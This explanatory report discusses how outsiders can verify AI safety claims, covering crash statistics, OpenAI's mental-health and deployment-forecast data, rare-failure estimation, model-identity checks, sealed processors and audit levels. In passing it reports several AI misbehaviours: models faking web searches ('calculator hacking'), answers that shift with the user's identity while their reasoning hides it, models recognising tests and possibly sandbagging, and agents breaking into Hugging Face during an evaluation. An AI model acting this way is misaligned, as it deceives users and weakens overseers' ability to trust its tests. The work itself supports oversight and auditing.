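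Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that all operators of driverless cars must file with the federal road safety regulator. It uses police reports to classify injuries as serious, and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The human figures come from police records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because people don't report about 32 percent of them to the police. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74 percent instead of 82 percent. It doesn't adjust the human rates in the other two rows, which probably understates its advantage there.

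Insurance claims provide a partly independent check on a developer's safety record, because people seeking compensation file them. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars. Compared with only recent models of human-driven cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so the age of the vehicles explains little of the difference.

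Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo's own account of its method shows three limitations. The method excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data would not count an untouched vehicle either. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison does not show that Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver. The record also combines many versions of the software, so years of good driving could mask a recent decline in safety.

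Still, outsiders can redo the calculation by downloading the mileage, the ID number of every crash report and the benchmark data. No AI laboratory publishes comparable data for a chatbot.

### ChatGPT and users in distress

The best-known attempt by a chatbot developer to produce a safety record is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimated how many users showed signs of distress and how well an updated version of GPT-5 responded to them. The last two columns give the share of responses that followed OpenAI's guidelines in tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each.

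| Sign of distress | Weekly users | Messages | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

Even small percentages of ChatGPT's users represent many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the percentages had not changed by then, about 1.4 million people a week were showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

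Such small shares are hard to measure. If 100 of a million messages showed signs of psychosis, a detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the others would find 90 real cases and flag about 10,000 ordinary messages. Counting flags would then overstate the number of real cases about a hundredfold. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change materially.

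OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that language models graded the compliance tests. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately reviewed more than 1,800 responses, and agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable 71 to 77 percent of the time. Two reviewers who each rejected half the responses at random would agree 50 percent of the time, so the experts' agreement was better than chance but modest. Because the experts disagreed on about a quarter of the responses, no automated grader could match expert opinion closely.

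The size of the improvement depended heavily on the measure. For psychosis and mania, a drop of about 90 percent in bad responses can be inferred from the automated tests, while OpenAI estimated a drop of 65 percent from real traffic and the clinicians found one of 39 percent. These figures do not contradict each other, because the clinicians compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o. But a reader who saw only one figure would get a very different impression depending on which it was.

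Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, argued in a *New York Times* essay, reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, that the company should prove its claims about mental health and publish regular reports on the risks, perhaps every quarter. Deepfake Watch quotes his complaint that OpenAI gave the prevalence figures "without comparison to rates from the past few months". He was right, because OpenAI gave the percentage by which bad responses had fallen but not the starting rate, so nobody could work out how many remained.

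### What OpenAI published later

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published some of those rates in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They used the method behind OpenAI's forecast for Astra, having each new model rewrite the last answer in real past ChatGPT conversations. After each release, they measured the actual rate of bad answers with the same automated graders.

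They registered predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 Thinking. The team revised the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. Four of the results, per 100,000 responses, were:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
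| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, mostly because the simulation did not reproduce the real software closely enough. The emotional reliance result is more worrying for users. The forecast was slightly below the previous model's rate, but the actual rate more than doubled. The fall in unsafe help with self-harm could easily be chance, since there were only a few dozen cases.

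These figures cover only "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, and only users who let OpenAI use their chats to make improvements. They also give bad responses as a share of all responses, rather than of responses to people in distress. They therefore don't continue the October series, and Adler's question about whether distress among ChatGPT's users is rising or falling remains unanswered.

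The forecasts had mixed success. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that they were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and that the method clearly beat the alternatives for misbehaviours whose rates changed by at least half. Across earlier releases, it also predicted the direction of such changes correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 for OpenAI's usual tests. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 20 categories, the forecasts did no better on average than assuming the new model would behave like the old one. The paper states this plainly, but OpenAI's public summary leaves it out.

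The method also cannot detect very rare failures. OpenAI puts its limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Detecting misbehaviour that nobody has thought of is harder still. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would detect a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown types. With about 700,000 samples, they could rule out only new types that occurred more often than about 1 in 35,000. This amounts to a "rule of twenty", in which n samples give an upper limit of about 20/n on how often a new type occurs.

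Outsiders can try the same kind of forecast with public data. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of older chats, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. That seems accurate enough to spot a large problem but not to confirm a precise rate.

### Extrapolating from small tests

Direct testing would need about three billion clean responses to rule out a failure that happens once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from far fewer responses. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

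Jones and colleagues measured how close each request comes to causing a failure. A model may refuse a request every time a tester tries it and still have a 1 in 3,000 chance of answering it. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests tends to grow in a regular way as the set gets larger. If p is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, then −ln p shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

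In an invented example, that factor is one half:

| Number of requests | −ln p | Chance of failure on the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A tester who ran only the first thousand requests would probably see no failures, but could predict the last two rows by fitting a line to the riskiest requests. Jones and colleagues fitted their line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in each test.

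They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using another model to write 100,000 requests for each. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. Some errors were very large, and the average was a factor of about 50, though nearly all of these probabilities were small. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest, was off by a factor of about 250. It also made the more dangerous error, guessing too low, 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

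Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation. A smaller test sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

These forecasts are a real advance on reporting that a test found no failures, but they do not yet support a claim about a deployed product. They extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and going from a thousand test requests to a billion in deployment takes six. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future requests would resemble the tested ones, so the study did not cover attackers who change their methods when the old ones fail.

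*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a later method that breaks a rare event into more common steps. If 1 percent of responses reach a first warning level, 1 percent of those reach a second and 1 percent of those become failures, the failure rate is one in a million. A tester can estimate the rate at each step from a few thousand samples, but needs a score that rises steadily as a response approaches failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources. Resource use is easy to score in this way, while deception is much harder.

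### When nobody reports an incident

An incident is counted only if someone notices it and reports it to whoever keeps the count. A lack of reported incidents, which developers and their customers sometimes cite as evidence of safety, can therefore also mean that incidents went unnoticed or unreported.

Suppose the true rate of severe errors in Pieces' 5.4 million summaries were one in 10,000, ten times the advertised maximum, for a total of about 540. If busy doctors noticed one in 20 of these errors and reported one in 20 of the ones they noticed, the expected number of reports would be 1.35, and there would be a 26 percent chance of none.

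Uneven reporting can also make a careful company look bad. Waymo must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, while human drivers fail to report about 60 percent of property damage crashes to the police. Comparing the two counts directly would make Waymo look far more dangerous than it is, so the company focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

A person harmed by a chatbot's wrong answer may not realise that it was wrong, and the developer usually holds the only full record. A legal duty to report incidents cannot reveal those that the developer's own systems miss. In a post about its safeguards, OpenAI wrote that harmful content had sometimes got through because its classifier, the software that rates each message, rated the content as less severe than it was. An incident count based on that classifier would miss the same cases.

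Developers also have to know what to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misaligned behaviour that Williams and colleagues measured. OpenAI was not tracking this behaviour when it released the model, so it would have counted no incidents.

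## Showing that the tested model is the one people use

A test result applies to the software that the tester ran. If customers get a different version or different settings, the result may be weak evidence about what they are using. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has dealt with this problem since 2000 in its tests of face recognition software, which checks whether two photographs show the same person or searches a database for a matching face.

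### How NIST tests face recognition

Vendors send NIST a finished face recognition program, and NIST runs it on its own computers. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out the rules. The program may not learn from the test images or contact a server. If it tries to open a connection, NIST stops all of that vendor's tests and deletes its reports. Vendors can submit only once every four months, partly because more frequent attempts would let them tune their software to the test.

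Before the real test, the vendor and NIST both run the program on the same validation images. Identical outputs confirm that NIST has a working copy of the program the vendor meant to send.

Vendors never see the images used in NIST's real test. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2020 report from the US Congress's auditing agency, says that software is best tested on faces it has not seen before, and that the agencies supplying the photographs mostly forbid NIST to release them. Romine told Congress in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* that the 2019 round of tests covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

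The programme also makes selective reporting harder. Under the *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), NIST publishes all results with the vendor's name. A vendor can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives its software. The programme has since changed its name, but the submission procedures are the same, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page last updated in April 2025.

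### How a product can differ from the submission

The agreement does not require the submitted software to be on sale or in use. Romine described the submissions as prototypes that are not necessarily available as mature products. A vendor could therefore get a good result with software that customers cannot buy.

Even when a vendor sells the algorithm it submitted for testing, customers may be running another version. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) reports that one company's new algorithm placed 178th in a category where its predecessor had placed 289th. The new ranking would badly mislead a customer who had not upgraded.

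Something similar happened with the UK's Police National Database, which used version 5.5 of Cognitec's face recognition program. According to Biometric Update, version 5.9 had a newer algorithm, and Cognitec had completely replaced the part that finds faces between the two versions. Cognitec had sent several algorithms to NIST, but the police could probably learn little about the software they were running from its latest result there.

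The UK government eventually paid the national measurement laboratory to test the right version, 5.5. The laboratory found higher error rates for women, older people and people with darker skin (NPL, 2025). The Home Office responded by buying a new algorithm that, it says, police can use "at settings with no significant demographic variation".

Those settings matter because the user chooses the threshold, which is how similar two faces must look before the software reports a match. Lowering it produces more true matches but also more false ones. NIST runs some comparisons at a fixed threshold, and a police force that picks another will get different error rates from the same program. The force's photographs may also be worse than NIST's. In its 2019 report, which ASIS International quotes, NIST advises owners to measure their algorithm's accuracy on the images they use it on.

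A poor NIST result can still be evidence against a vendor's claims. It is more informative about the product than a good result, because a vendor has little reason to submit something worse than its product. IntelliVision, for example, had advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. In a complaint against the company, the FTC (the US consumer protection agency) pointed out that none of IntelliVision's submissions was among NIST's top 100 on one measure.

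### What changes between a language model's test and its release

NIST has the program on its own machines, but someone testing a leading language model usually sends questions to the developer's servers and has to trust that the model answering is the one customers will get.

The tested model may differ from the one people use, because developers keep training a model until shortly before release and outside testers often get an earlier snapshot. Apollo Research, for example, tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. Meta's well-known Llama 4 score came from a version that the public could not download. After release, a company may also compress the model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run but can slightly change its answers.

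The scaffold can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) says that a scaffold, or "harness", can determine whether an ability shows up in a test at all. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the scaffold condensed earlier work so that the model could still see the important parts.

The amount of computation a model can use has a similar effect. OpenAI cites hacking exercises in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI concludes that such a score describes what a model did within a given limit and should not be presented as the most it can do.

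Businesses that build products on a model also add their own instructions. UK AISI, the same government institute, tested whether 17 text models and 6 speech models would admit to being AI when a person asked. When asked directly, the text models admitted it between 8 and 92 percent of the time. The wording of the question explained 26 to 37 percent of the variation in answers, while the choice of model explained only 10 to 18 percent. A single instruction to hide being AI brought even the best models below 30 percent. A customer service bot could therefore deny being AI even if its underlying model had passed a test of whether it would admit it.

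Fathom, which campaigns for licensed outside verifiers, compares testing a model in isolation to crash-testing an engine without the car (*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*). The comparison works well for claims about what customers will experience. When checking claims about danger, though, a tester may want conditions that differ from the product's. OpenAI (2026) explains that some hacking tests use weakened safeguards to measure what the model could do without them.

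OpenAI's playbook therefore recommends fitting the test setup to the claim. To show that a model can't do something dangerous, testers should give it the best scaffold and budget a capable user would have, because a weak setup would hide the ability. To show that safeguards work, they should test them against the strongest attack a realistic opponent could mount. To compare two models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either the same scaffold or a standard set of scaffolds chosen in advance.

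The playbook says reports should name the model, its reasoning setting, tools, scaffold, safeguards and budget. Those details would have resolved several of the discrepancies in OpenAI's own claims about Astra. OpenAI offers its own Codex software as an example of a shared scaffold for comparing coding agents, but that choice may favour OpenAI's models.

### Comparing samples of answers

NIST can check its copy of a program by looking for identical outputs. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two exact copies will give different answers to the same question. A tester has to judge whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model.

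*Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced a way to do this for models whose weights anyone can download. The tester runs a trusted copy, sends the same prompts to a commercial service, and measures how similar the answers are. One simple measure of similarity is the share of positions at which two answers have the same character. The test then calculates

difference = (average similarity between two trusted answers) + (average similarity between two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity between a trusted answer and a service answer).

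Statisticians call this the maximum mean discrepancy. If the two models are the same, all three averages are about equal and the difference is close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 60 percent of positions, but a trusted answer and a service answer match at only 50 percent. The difference is then 0.6 + 0.6 − (2 × 0.5), or 0.2. To check whether chance could explain it, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two piles many times and see how often a difference that large appears.

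The measure of similarity determines which differences the test can detect. A crude measure may show no difference between two models that differ. Counting only identical answers as similar would eventually reveal any difference, but long answers almost never repeat exactly, so the tester would need an enormous number of them. Matching characters position by position is a compromise that works with small samples.

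With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught 77 percent of the alterations the researchers deliberately made, such as compressing or retraining the model. They then tried it on services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. The test can't identify the cause of a difference, so this result doesn't show that any of the companies cheated their customers or that their versions were worse.

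Researchers have since made such tests more efficient. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester generates about 100 answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model, then ranks all the answers, including the service's, by how expected they are under that copy's probabilities. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If its answers cluster at one end over many prompts, the service is running a different model.

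*DiFR* removes most of the randomness. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then uses a random number to pick one. If the service reveals the seed for its random numbers, a tester with the same model can predict nearly every token, with occasional mismatches caused by hardware rounding. With this method, the researchers could detect a heavily compressed model almost without error from 300 tokens of output.

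All these methods need a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have if the model is proprietary. Outsiders could instead save the answers they collect during a safety test and compare them with the public service's answers a month later. That would show whether something had changed since the test, but a new filter or a harmless update could change the answers just as a swapped model could.

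A service that switches models only occasionally is much harder to catch. If the service sends a random share s of requests to another model, the difference is s² times what it would be if every request went there. For example, a share of 8 percent cuts a difference of 0.2 to about 0.0013, and the tester needs roughly 150 times as many answers to detect it. If the models differ only on rare requests, the tester also has to think to test those requests.

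### Hashes, proofs and sealed processors

Cryptography can replace some of this guesswork. The simplest tool is a hash, the short code that Anthropic already publishes for its findings about software flaws. A developer could publish the hash of a model's weights, and a reviewer who has the weights could recalculate the hash and attach it to the test result. An ordinary processor can hash a terabyte in well under an hour. The hash should also cover the scaffold, instructions and safeguards, since changing any of them can change the result.

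A published hash identifies the model the reviewer tested, but customers never see the weights, so they can't check which file the developer's servers have loaded. Two other methods are meant to address this problem.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. For a language model, it works roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights, much as a hash does.
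2. It runs the model on a question and publishes the answer.
3. Its software rewrites every step of the calculation as equations and produces a short proof that the committed weights satisfy them.
4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The checker can verify the calculation without repeating it by using a property of polynomials, which are expressions such as x³ + 2x. Two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points. The prover encodes the claimed calculation and the correct one as polynomials, and the checker picks a point at random from an enormous range. If the claimed calculation is false, its polynomial will almost certainly have the wrong value at that point. Random numbers mixed into the proof keep the weights hidden.

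The difficulty is that the proof takes a long time to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) in just under 15 minutes. Without a proof, such a pass takes a second or less. At that rate, proving the answers to a 500-question test would take about five days on one machine, which is practical for an important audit but far too slow for a public chatbot. Some openly available models now have more than a trillion parameters. If the time grows in proportion, a pass that used a trillion would take about 19 hours to prove. Proof systems are getting faster, but they still need to become much faster.

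Sealed processors require much less computation. They run a program in a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes using them for safety tests and describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1. The developer supplies encrypted weights and the auditor supplies encrypted questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. The processor hashes everything it loaded, runs the test, and signs a statement containing the hashes and the score. The signing key comes from the chip's manufacturer, so a reader can check that the signature is genuine.

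The same kind of processor can then handle requests from the public. In each session, it signs a statement identifying the model it has loaded, and the customer's software compares that model's hash with the one in the audit. This would link the tested model directly to the one people use, which neither a published hash nor a statistical test can do alone.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the protection slowed most typical queries by less than 7 percent, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. The main weakness is that the developer usually owns or rents the machine. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD servers that they could physically open. A developer with such a key could sign false statements. An audit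 would therefore also have to control access to the building, or use machines kept by someone other than the developer.

None of these methods fixes a bad test. A sealed processor will sign a score of 99 percent even if the questions leaked into the training data or the test was too easy to be informative. A developer could also run a sealed test 27 times and publish only the best result, unless the auditor counts the runs.

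### Models that answer differently for different people

A hash can show that the tested model has the same weights as the one people use, but not that it behaves the same way in use. The same model can behave differently depending on who is asking or what the question appears to be for.

In August 2026, researchers working with Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, tested whether Claude's answers depend on who the user appears to be. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, used the fact that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, shows the model the user's email address. The researchers invented or assembled 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They gave Claude the same questions under each identity, about 100 per task, and compared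 the answers with those given to the ordinary Americans.

Claude had to say how sure it was that it would follow through on a choice in an ethical dilemma, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade another AI answer, and respond to requests that might be harmful. These tasks were unrelated to who was asking.

With well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident about its own behaviour and 1.5 points less confident about solving the problems. Its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10, and it stopped to reason 4 percentage points more often when predicting its behaviour. Its overall refusal rate did not change. The shifts were smaller but in the same direction for unknown people at the same organisations, so the employer's name seems to explain part of the effect.

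Those averages are too small to change most conclusions about a model, but the shifts were much larger for a few people. For Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, the model's confidence about its own behaviour fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the result for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had sought or designed this treatment.

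The most extreme result among 280 people could be due to chance, as could the best score among 27 model variants. But eight standard deviations is far more than chance would produce, and the researchers repeated part of the experiment on 24 models from several developers. Askell's name lowered confidence in 22 of them, 16 by a statistically significant amount. A full repeat on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, also found the largest effects mostly among safety researchers, but Askell ranked only 45th.

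The choice of tasks is a better reason for caution. After a small pilot, Zhong and colleagues kept tasks that had shown an effect and dropped several that had not, including one in which the model judged whether another AI had cheated. They disclose this, and suggest that clear-cut questions leave less room for the user's identity to matter. Their averages therefore describe the kinds of task most likely to show the effect. They also mostly measured what models say in short exchanges, so their results don't show whether the effect grows or shrinks over a long task.

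Reading the model's reasoning did little to reveal the change. The user's identity came up in 30 percent of the reasoning records examined for Claude Opus 4.5, but in less than 2 percent for the newer Opus 4.7, whose answers still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63 percent, was an exception among recent models. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

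### Why recognition weakens a test

Models can also often recognise a test from its content. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts in which leading models distinguished tests from real use nearly as well as people did, although they too often mistook real use for a test. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when Anthropic and outside groups were testing it.

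Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's results. OpenAI's playbook describes how Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model showed clear signs of suspecting a test in 52 percent of cases, but still answered correctly. This is reassuring about whether it would deliberately score low to avoid being blocked, although a model that suspects its honesty is being tested has an obvious reason to answer honestly.

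A little algebra shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose that a model misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it. If it recognises a share a of tests, and mistakes a share b of real conversations for tests, then

real failure rate ÷ measured failure rate = (1 − b) ÷ (1 − a).

Suppose a model fails only when it does not think it is being tested. If it recognises 90 percent of tests and mistakes 20 percent of real conversations for tests, it would fail eight times as often in use as in testing. If it recognises every test, the measured failure rate is zero whatever the rate in use, and running more cases does not help. The rule of three then gives an upper limit only on the failure rate during tests.

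A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in real use, because a model may attack a computer network more freely if it classifies the network as simulated.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that testers need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. Steinhardt objected that sampling real conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. OpenAI's method of replaying past ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model partly meets both concerns, because the messages come from real users and the test happens before release. But the replay has to reproduce the real software closely, and it failed to do so for calculator hacking.

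## What an outside reviewer needs to see

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". A reviewer can't confirm or refute that rating by sampling its models' answers, because the rating depends partly on facts about the company, such as how likely its staff are to stop a model that tries to do harm.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report supports this rating with eight main claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown to Anthropic and pervasive, meaning not confined to particular situations.

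Anthropic offers four lines of evidence against unknown pervasive misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of them. Each line alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic combines them to conclude that it is "very unlikely".

Combining the four lines of evidence is reasonable if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that the model is misaligned, and the four lines would separately cut those odds by factors of 4, 2, 2 and 4. If the lines are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 64 and the chance of misalignment is about 1.5 percent. But if a model that hid its aims well would produce all four results anyway, the lines largely repeat one another, and the odds might fall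 only by a factor of 4, which leaves a 20 percent chance. To judge which case is closer to the truth, a reviewer needs detailed knowledge of how Anthropic trained and tested its models, and most of that knowledge is inside the company.

### What each kind of access adds

Anyone can query a released model, and that is enough to test many claims about what customers will experience. But querying is a poor way to find out the worst the model could do. If a reviewer asks for a cyberattack plan and gets a refusal, they can't tell whether the model lacks the skill, has the skill but declines, or never received the request because a filter blocked it.

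A version without safeguards lacks the filter and most of the refusals. Testing it matters because many risk arguments rest on the claim that a model is not yet capable enough to cause a disaster. If this version fails at a task even with good tools and plenty of computation, the quality of the safeguards hardly matters for that task. If it succeeds, the developer needs another reason to think the model is safe. Failure doesn't settle whether the model is capable of the task, though, because it could be deliberately underperforming.

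A model's written reasoning can help a reviewer tell whether it made a mistake or followed a plan. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a log of their commands would have shown what they did but not why. METR also examined their reasoning and concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. But written reasoning is an incomplete record. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, changed its answers depending on who the user was but hardly ever mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning.

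A reviewer who has the model's weights can train it further. Extra training on correct answers can bring out an ability that a model was holding back, so a model that still fails after this training probably lacks the ability. The reviewer can also study the model's internal calculations, which may be harder to disguise than its words, although researchers only partly understand them. The reviewer can do all of this on the developer's machines, without taking a copy of the model away.

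With internal documents and test logs, a reviewer can find tests that a developer didn't mention and check the developer's summaries. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, which was based partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one in its summary. It also criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and pointed out that the argument left out the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it.

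Even a small miscount like this one matters in a small survey. If 20 people all answer "no", the 95 percent upper limit on the share of a larger staff who would answer "yes" is still about 14 percent. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with "very low" from the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

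Interviews can fill gaps in the documents. A reviewer can ask the person who ran a test which runs they threw out and why, then ask a colleague the same question separately. Staff can also explain apparent conflicts between what they believe and what the company publishes. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. That estimate can be consistent with rating today's models as low risk, because the two judgements cover different periods. An interviewer could ask what Hubinger expects to change and whether the company would notice the change.

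### The AI Assurance Levels

A reviewer who read a summary and one who spent months with a company's records can both say they audited it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how strongly an audit supports a developer's claims. They apply the scale to "frontier" developers, whose models are no more than a year behind the best.

| Level | What the audit covers | What readers can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
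|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, over a limited period | The claims hold up if the company's information is accurate | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | The company as a whole, with more non-public information | The findings depend less on the company's own statements | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
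| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems, processes and risks, with less taken on trust | Confidence is higher, but serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The full range, with continuous checks | The company is not deceiving the auditors about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

Auditing the whole company rather than a single system matters because a model can do harm without being released to the public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so an audit of OpenAI's released products would have missed the danger. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company trains its models, allocates its computing power and makes safety decisions, as well as the models themselves.

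AAL-4 is much more demanding because everything a reviewer has may have come from the company under review. A careful reader who would notice a bad argument in a document can easily miss the absence of a log. A reviewer could compare the tests that a company reports with independent records of its computing. If the records show 10,000 hours of processor time spent on evaluation and the reported tests account for 6,000, the other 4,000 need to be explained. Hashes and sealed processors would also help, since they replace some of the company's statements with evidence that is harder to fake.

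Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, so that it lapses when those conditions change. A finding about a company's safety culture might last a year, while one about a model could be out of date after the next update.

### METR's review of the August risk report

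In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". METR had more evidence in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. There, METR (2026) drew on non-public evidence from the company and on its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete.

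Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect METR's conclusions. A right to veto gives readers most reason to doubt favourable reviews, because they can't know how many unfavourable ones a company has blocked. This review was critical and was still published, so Anthropic's right to veto it is little reason to doubt it.

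METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But it agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

A reviewer's reason for agreeing with a developer's safety claim matters as much as the verdict. The risk is roughly the chance that a model has harmful aims, times the chance that a model with such aims could cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, times the chance that nobody would stop it. With invented figures of 10, 1 and 50 percent, the risk is 0.05 percent. If the next model is more capable and the second figure rises to 40 percent, the risk becomes 2 percent, even though the model is no more likely to have harmful aims and the safeguards are no worse. An argument that rests on limited capability therefore has to be made again for each new model, because developers are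 working hard to make models more capable.

METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk, which is a serious weakness in any test. Suppose a method returns "low" every time the risk is low, but also 80 percent of the time when the risk is high. A "low" result then raises the odds that the risk is low by a factor of only 1.25.

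A reviewer can reject much of Anthropic's case and still agree with its conclusion for other reasons. METR had taken much the same position in May, when it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate.

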